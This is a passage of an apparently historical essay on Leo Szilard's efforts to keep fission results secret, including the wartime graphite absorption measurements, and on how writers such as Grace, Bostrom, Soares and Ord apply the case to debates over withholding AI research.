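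The second attempt to limit publication went better. War had already stopped most publication on fission in Britain, France and Germany, leaving America as the main remaining source. In February 1940 Szilard sent the *Physical Review* a paper on how to build a reactor and asked the editor to delay it. He also used the paper to put pressure on the government, and Einstein wrote that it would appear in due course if the government took no interest. That May, Louis Turner of Princeton predicted that a reactor would make a new element capable of fission, later named plutonium, and Szilard persuaded him to hold back his paper as well. But in June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making that element, without seeing the connection.

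The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a voluntary review. Journal editors sent Breit papers they were unsure about publishing, and he usually circulated them to a six-member subcommittee on uranium. Smyth calls the arrangement very successful but adds that war work soon occupied most physicists and left few papers to review.

### Graphite and the German project

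The most important result that the Americans withheld may have been a measurement of carbon's neutron absorption. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, which is a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was very scarce. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram took Szilard's side.

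German physicists later concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure for carbon's absorption might conceivably have changed the course of the war. He also notes that the secrecy harmed the Allies, since the French physicists who escaped to England were committed to heavy water and the British followed them.

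*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) challenges the usual story that Germany ruled out graphite because of a blunder. The figures below are cross sections, which use the area of a target to express how likely a nucleus is to absorb a neutron.

| Source of the figure | Date | Absorption by pure carbon (millibarns) |
|---|---|---|
| Werner Heisenberg, prediction | 1939 | 3.0 |
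| Anderson and Fermi, Columbia | April 1940 | 3.0 |
| Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, Heidelberg | January 1941 | 7.5 ± 1 |
| Repeat of Fermi's measurement, Chicago | 1942 | 4.9 |
| Park and colleagues, computer simulation | Modern | 3.15 |

Bothe let neutrons spread through a sphere of graphite bricks and measured how far they travelled. He then used this formula:

σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

Here σₐ is the absorption cross section, *N* the number of atoms per unit volume, σₛ the scattering cross section, and *L* the diffusion length, a measure of how far neutrons spread before being absorbed. He found *L* to be 36 centimetres and σₐ to be 9.2 millibarns for the graphite as a whole. Like Fermi, he used a value of σₛ that was about a fifth too low, which made his σₐ too high. Park and colleagues correct it to 7.7 millibarns, just under the 7.8 that a German theorist had calculated as the upper limit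 for a moderator in which neutrons could multiply.

The graphite was impure. About seven atoms in every million were boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Bothe burned some of the graphite and measured the ash to allow for impurities, but much of the boron had escaped during burning, so he blamed the carbon. Fermi's 3.0 was close to the truth mostly by luck. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) also attributes the error to the graphite rather than to Bothe's measurements. It also cites the physicist Rudolf Peierls's explanation that the Germans never carefully estimated the critical size for a fast chain reaction and so expected a bomb to be much larger than necessary. The graphite figure would not have corrected that mistake.

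The Germans also found the boron themselves. Wilhelm Hanle, at Göttingen, reported it in April 1941, and an army review of February 1942 acknowledged his finding but judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, in January 1940, and needed its own coke for steel. The Americans succeeded only after finding an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania and giving graphite the highest wartime priority.

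This greatly weakens Weart's suggestion but does not refute it. Hanle's result came after Bothe had rejected carbon. If the American figure, which was identical to Heisenberg's prediction, had been published in spring 1940, Bothe would have had good reason to suspect his graphite from the start. Secrecy probably deprived the Germans of a useful clue, but it is doubtful that they could have used it to build a graphite reactor.

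### Why the two efforts turned out differently

Szilard needed only one government department's consent to keep the patent secret, because no other physicist was working on the idea. In 1939 he needed the agreement of every laboratory that could do the neutron experiment, including a rival group in Paris that had strong reasons to publish first. By 1940 the war had stopped most foreign competitors from publishing, and Breit could control the publication of much of the remaining work through a few American editors.

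Szilard kept the chain reaction out of print while it was still years from being useful, and other physicists could work it out for themselves by the time it mattered. Weart counts only two groups doing the decisive experiment in spring 1939, one in Paris and one in New York. Each believed that many others were close behind, so restraint looked pointless, although an agreement between the two might have gained some time.

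Keeping the patent secret also mattered less than keeping the measurement of carbon's neutron absorption secret. The patent contained a general idea that physicists needed only weeks to think of once they knew about fission. The carbon measurement was much harder to replace. Anderson and Fermi had needed four tons of graphite to make it, and Bothe got the wrong answer when he tried.

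## How the case is used in arguments about withholding AI research

Few writers who apply Szilard's story to AI rely on the secret patent. Most use his foresight in 1933, the secrecy campaign of 1939–40, or the letter of August 1939 in which he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that atomic bombs might be possible. The choice of episode matters because Szilard assigned the patent to keep his idea secret, whereas he and Einstein wrote the letter to prompt government action.

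### Katja Grace's report for MIRI

The longest study of the case with AI in mind is Katja Grace's 72-page report of 2015, *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons*. Grace wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's announcement, *New report*, explains that people had cited Szilard as someone who foresaw a disruptive technology years ahead and reduced the risk. MIRI wanted to know whether this was true and whether it held lessons for AI. Grace consulted primary and secondary sources and conducted two interviews, one with Wellerstein. MIRI cautioned that nobody had separately vetted her conclusions.

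Grace found it unclear whether Szilard meant the patent to hide the technology or to bring it to the military's attention, and concluded that "it did neither". It is easy to accept that the patent failed to draw the military's attention. The claim that it failed to hide the technology needs qualifying, because the patent itself stayed secret and other physicists reached the chain reaction without it.

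Grace thought more highly of the 1939–40 campaign, in which Szilard persuaded physicists to withhold many sensitive results. She judged that his efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone, but that this may have made little difference because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons. According to MIRI's summary, the campaign largely ended when Joliot-Curie refused to hold back a paper. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a page from the American energy department's information office, gives a similar account. Both are fair descriptions of the spring of 1939, but they leave out 1940, when Szilard got both the carbon measurement and Turner's plutonium paper withheld.

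### Keeping a dangerous idea private

The simplest lesson from Szilard's case is that someone who sees a dangerous idea early should keep it secret. *A brief history of ethically concerned scientists*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, comes close to drawing that lesson from the patent. It lists Szilard with inventors such as Leonardo da Vinci, who would not publish his plans for submarines, and John Napier, who kept the details of a new kind of artillery to himself. The list ends with computer scientists worried about AI. The essay does not recommend secrecy, since other scientists on the list changed fields or campaigned in public, and it leaves readers to judge which of them did best.

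The essay's version of the patent is unreliable, though. In it, Szilard receives the patent in 1934 and transfers it two years later for fear that Nazi scientists will find it. In fact, he only applied for it in 1934, and his letters from 1936 do not mention Germany. This version makes the patent look like a precedent for secrecy against a known enemy.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary for this debate in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defined an information hazard as a risk from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguished data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, from idea hazards, where a general idea creates the risk without detailed instructions. One of his examples of an idea hazard is the idea of using fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance that "a suitably prepared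 developer requires".

By that standard, Szilard's patent was a weak idea hazard in 1936, since nobody was suitably prepared before the discovery of fission. The 1940 carbon measurement was a data hazard and more serious. Bostrom cites Szilard for his foresight, writing in a note that Szilard's example suggests physicists could have avoided much of their naivety about the consequences of their work as early as 1933. He does not conclude that they should have kept quiet. He thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, and that a researcher can also respond by putting less effort into finding the information.

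The computer scientist Stuart Russell also uses the case to make a point about foresight. He tells the story of Rutherford's "moonshine" speech and Szilard's walk in his book on AI risk. According to *Human Compatible*, Human Journey's short account of the book, Russell's point is that breakthroughs are unpredictable, so it is unsafe to assume that general AI is impossible or very distant. This is an argument for preparing early, and someone could accept it and still publish all their research.

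In 2018 MIRI went further in practice by making its research "nondisclosed-by-default", so most results would stay inside the organisation unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Nate Soares (2018) explains the policy in *2018 update our new research directions* without mentioning Szilard, although MIRI had published Grace's report three years earlier. His argument is nevertheless the most developed case for withholding capabilities-relevant insights, which are ideas that would help others build more powerful AI systems, whatever their author intended.

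MIRI was working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Soares thought this work might resemble interval arithmetic, a method of calculating with upper and lower bounds so that errors cannot grow unnoticed. Interval arithmetic makes calculations more trustworthy but not faster, so publishing it carries no risk. The work might instead resemble probability theory, which cannot recognise a picture of a cat but was central to discovering the methods that can. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind of insight a researcher had found, because the consequences might take five or ten years to appear, so he favoured long delays before publishing.

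He also had a psychological reason. MIRI's researchers reported that they avoided ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. They found they could think more freely in closed rooms or at retreats, where everyone understood that their ideas would not be shared outside. Szilard seems to have had no such trouble, but he did speak more freely in private.

### Why private secrecy may fail

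In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that Szilard discovers in 1933 that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Szilard wants to keep other physicists from making the same discovery, but few will agree to stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them would spread the secret. As physics advances, a discovery that once took a genius comes within reach of any able student. In Bostrom's scenario, even a government ban on nuclear physics would fail, because physicists would speculate about the reason for it and some would guess correctly.

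Bostrom bases his hypothetical Szilard's attempts at persuasion on the real campaign of 1939–40. The patent avoided the dilemma only because the real Szilard had no competitors to persuade.

In a note, Bostrom describes scientists' attempts at self-censorship as apparently half-hearted and ineffectual. He stresses "apparently" because a completely successful attempt might leave no public record. So hidden successes may exist, but some may have achieved as little as Szilard's patent did.

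The philosopher Toby Ord, one of the few writers on AI to cite the patent, writes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that Szilard told few people about the chain reaction and transferred his application to the navy to keep it secret. Ord then gives a reason to doubt that this protected much: the Soviet physicist Lev Landau thought of a neutron chain reaction independently in 1934, two years before the Admiralty accepted the patent. Landau did not publish the idea or give it much importance, but he mentioned it to Rudolf Peierls, who later helped convince the British government that a bomb was possible.

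Withholding information can also reveal that it is important. According to Ord, Soviet scientists inferred in 1940 that the Americans were working on a bomb because the names of leading physicists had vanished from the journals. After the war, the Americans deleted a sentence about reactor poisoning, which can stop a reactor from working, from the second release of Smyth's official history. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important. Szilard's patent did not carry this risk because nobody was expecting to read it.

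Ord's history also contains evidence that makes it harder to be sure that withholding Fermi's carbon measurement mattered. Soviet physicists published their findings on graphite and heavy water as moderators in 1940, and the countries that would have gained most appear not to have noticed. German physicists might also have overlooked Fermi's measurement if it had been published, although a paper from Fermi would have been harder to miss.

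### Handing the idea to a government

In the essay *Are you really in a race?*, Haydn Belfield warns people who think their country must hurry to build advanced AI before a rival does. Belfield's examples are the Einstein letter and the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. Szilard and his colleagues believed they were racing Nazi Germany, but the Germans decided in 1942 against a project on that scale. Belfield thinks the American effort mainly sped up a dangerous technology. Christian Ruhl, of the charitable organisation Founders Pledge, replied that the scientists made the right decision given what they knew, because they could not rule out that a murderous regime would get nuclear weapons first.

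There is also some doubt about how much the letter sped things up. According to MIRI, it led Roosevelt to set up an advisory committee on uranium, but the committee does not seem to have caused the later acceleration. Wellerstein told Grace that the turning point came in 1941, when British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible and convinced Vannevar Bush, the administrator who then took control of the American work. He suspects a similar committee would have appeared without the letter. Ord gives Szilard more credit for starting the American government's commitment, but also attributes the major expansion to the British results.

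There is no sign that the army or the navy acted on Szilard's patent, so the case does not support the claim that telling a government about an invention speeds up its military use. But the terms of the assignment illustrate how little control an inventor keeps after handing a patent to a government.

Other scientists experienced this loss of control when the stakes were higher. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, summarises a study by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis of physicists who tried to influence nuclear policy. In 1944 Niels Bohr, hoping to prevent an arms race, urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb. Roosevelt told Bohr he agreed, but the next month he and Churchill decided to keep the project secret and put Bohr under surveillance. In 1945, as part of his effort to stop the use of the bomb on Japanese cities, Szilard drafted a petition to President Truman,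 who probably never saw it.

Burja and Lerangis conclude that the only reliable way to affect decisions is to be the person who makes them. Langosco accepts only a weaker claim, that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they work in. He applies it to AI researchers who worry about catastrophe but do not decide what their laboratories build or publish. A reader of the summary objected that Szilard and Bohr had far more access than most scientists and failed because their governments wanted something else. That seems to explain their failure better than poor tactics do, but it is no more reassuring for a researcher deciding whether to confide in a government.

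The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote early warnings about intelligent machines, reached the opposite conclusion from the one Szilard reached in 1936. After Hiroshima, he refused to send one of his papers to a researcher at an aircraft company. *A brief history of ethically concerned scientists* recounts that Wiener thought the atomic scientists had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they were "least inclined to trust". He admitted that the company could find the paper elsewhere with enough effort, so his refusal was mainly a protest.

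### Secrecy and uncorrected errors

Bohr opposed Szilard's campaign because he believed science had to be open for the world to progress. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz later made a more practical argument, which Bostrom quotes in *Information Hazards*. Kantrowitz held that people inside a secret system come to treat access to secrets as a source of status and power, which gives them a reason to defend secrecy whether or not it helps. He thought that in peacetime a country would be militarily stronger if it was open, even if its rivals were not. His argument is about national security in general and does not depend on Szilard's case.

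Szilard's patent could be used to argue that withholding research limits criticism of it. Publication would have exposed his claims about multiple neutrons to physicists who could challenge them. He could still ask for criticism privately, as he did when he wrote to Cockcroft, so secrecy reduced the scrutiny without removing it.

Isolation also held back whole wartime projects. Ord notes that for two years, until the British told them, the Americans did not consider a uranium bomb that used fast neutrons, the only kind that would explode properly. Soviet physicists assumed that the uranium in a reactor had to be mixed evenly with the moderator, and concluded that such a reactor could not run on natural uranium. They did not correct their mistake until 1943, when spies reported that the British and Americans were working on a natural-uranium reactor.

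### How soon others would find the idea

These positions differ partly because their holders disagree about how soon someone else would have the same idea. The nuclear case does not give a single answer. The dates below come from Ord's history.

| Idea | First to have it | Next to have it | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron chain reaction, before fission | Szilard, 1933 | Landau, 1934 | About a year |
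| Chain reaction by fission | Szilard, January 1939 | Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer | About a week |
| Plutonium as a bomb material | American physicists, May 1940 | German physicists, July 1940 | Two months |
| Reactor with lumps of uranium in a lattice | Szilard, July 1939 | Soviet physicists, 1943, after a hint from spies | About four years |

The plutonium example gives advocates of secrecy little support, since withholding Turner's paper can have gained two months at most. Their best example is the reactor lattice, which the Germans did not try until February 1945.

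An AI researcher with a new idea is usually closer to Szilard's position in 1939 than in 1934. Many groups work on similar systems and read the same papers, so when one group is ready for an idea, others probably are too. AI systems that carry out research may further shorten the time before another group has the same idea. A laboratory can set many copies of a system to work on a question that few people have time for, and rival laboratories using similar systems may get similar suggestions. An idea is most likely to stay secret if it comes from a direction nobody else is exploring, but like the patent, it may have no use until someone makes another discovery.

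Delaying a discovery can be useful even if someone else later makes it. Bostrom points out that a researcher whose work could not change the date of a discovery would be wasting time. If a technology is dangerous every month until someone builds a defence, a delay of one month can matter, but only if someone uses that month to prepare. No one used the time gained by keeping Szilard's patent secret to prepare for nuclear weapons, because almost no one knew there was anything to prepare for.

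### Who could hold the idea, and how sure its author must be

The Admiralty was an unusually convenient holder for Szilard's patent because it had no commercial reason to exploit it and apparently no wish to build anything. AI researchers may not find a similar holder. Many work for companies that would profit from a capabilities-relevant insight, so an idea kept from the public may still reach the people best able to use it. Soares suggested sharing some findings with closed safety groups that take security seriously and are committed to the common good, which resembles Szilard's 1935 proposal to circulate results among trusted physicists. Soares's suggestion leaves open who decides which groups qualify.

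The law is a poor substitute for voluntary secrecy. Bostrom describes the American Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets defence agencies block a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret, but the act does not bind an inventor who never applies for a patent. Information about nuclear weapons is different because American law classifies it from the start, whoever produces it.

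Secrecy may also outgrow its original purpose. Wellerstein told Grace that Szilard's most important contribution was getting physicists to think about secrecy as a practical matter. Their self-censorship developed into review by journals, then civilian government secrecy and, by 1943, military control. The people who built these arrangements expected them to be temporary, and even military planners thought most of the secrecy would end soon after the war.

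Szilard's success is weak evidence of how often worried scientists are right. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary", and he is famous because fission was later discovered. Researchers who hid ideas that came to nothing are mostly forgotten.

How much this matters depends on how much harm unnecessary secrecy would do. If Szilard had been wrong about the danger, keeping his patent secret would have done little harm, since few people wanted to read it. Soares was willing to treat insights near alignment as potentially dangerous until shown otherwise, though he knew this would have serious drawbacks.

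### What silence costs safety research

Soares expected that withholding research would make it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers, get useful criticism from outsiders and show donors that its work deserved support. Other groups would be unable to build on its results, and some might waste time repeating them. He thought withholding was still worthwhile, partly because early, half-formed work on alignment was not yet much use to anyone else.

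The nuclear case is a poor guide to the harm that withholding AI safety research can do. In wartime, secrecy can help by leaving a rival's error uncorrected, as the Allies found with German graphite. In safety research, an uncorrected error can endanger everyone. If a laboratory wrongly believes that its system is under control, people outside it may suffer from a mistake that a rival's unpublished result might have exposed.

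Ord thinks the bomb's history is useful but lists other differences between AI and the bomb. AI is not itself a weapon, companies and universities rather than national projects may develop it, and he saw no imminent total war. He recommends treating the history as another traveller's account of a nearby country, not as a map.

MIRI later turned towards policy and public outreach. One reader responding to *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* welcomed the change, reasoning that alignment research was unlikely to succeed in time and that someone therefore had to slow the development of more capable systems. Withholding MIRI's ideas could do little towards that, because other laboratories were advancing without them. Soares had already accepted in 2018 that useful findings would eventually have to reach the people building AI. Szilard's patent could serve his purpose while it stayed secret,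 but a method for making AI safe is of no use until developers adopt it.
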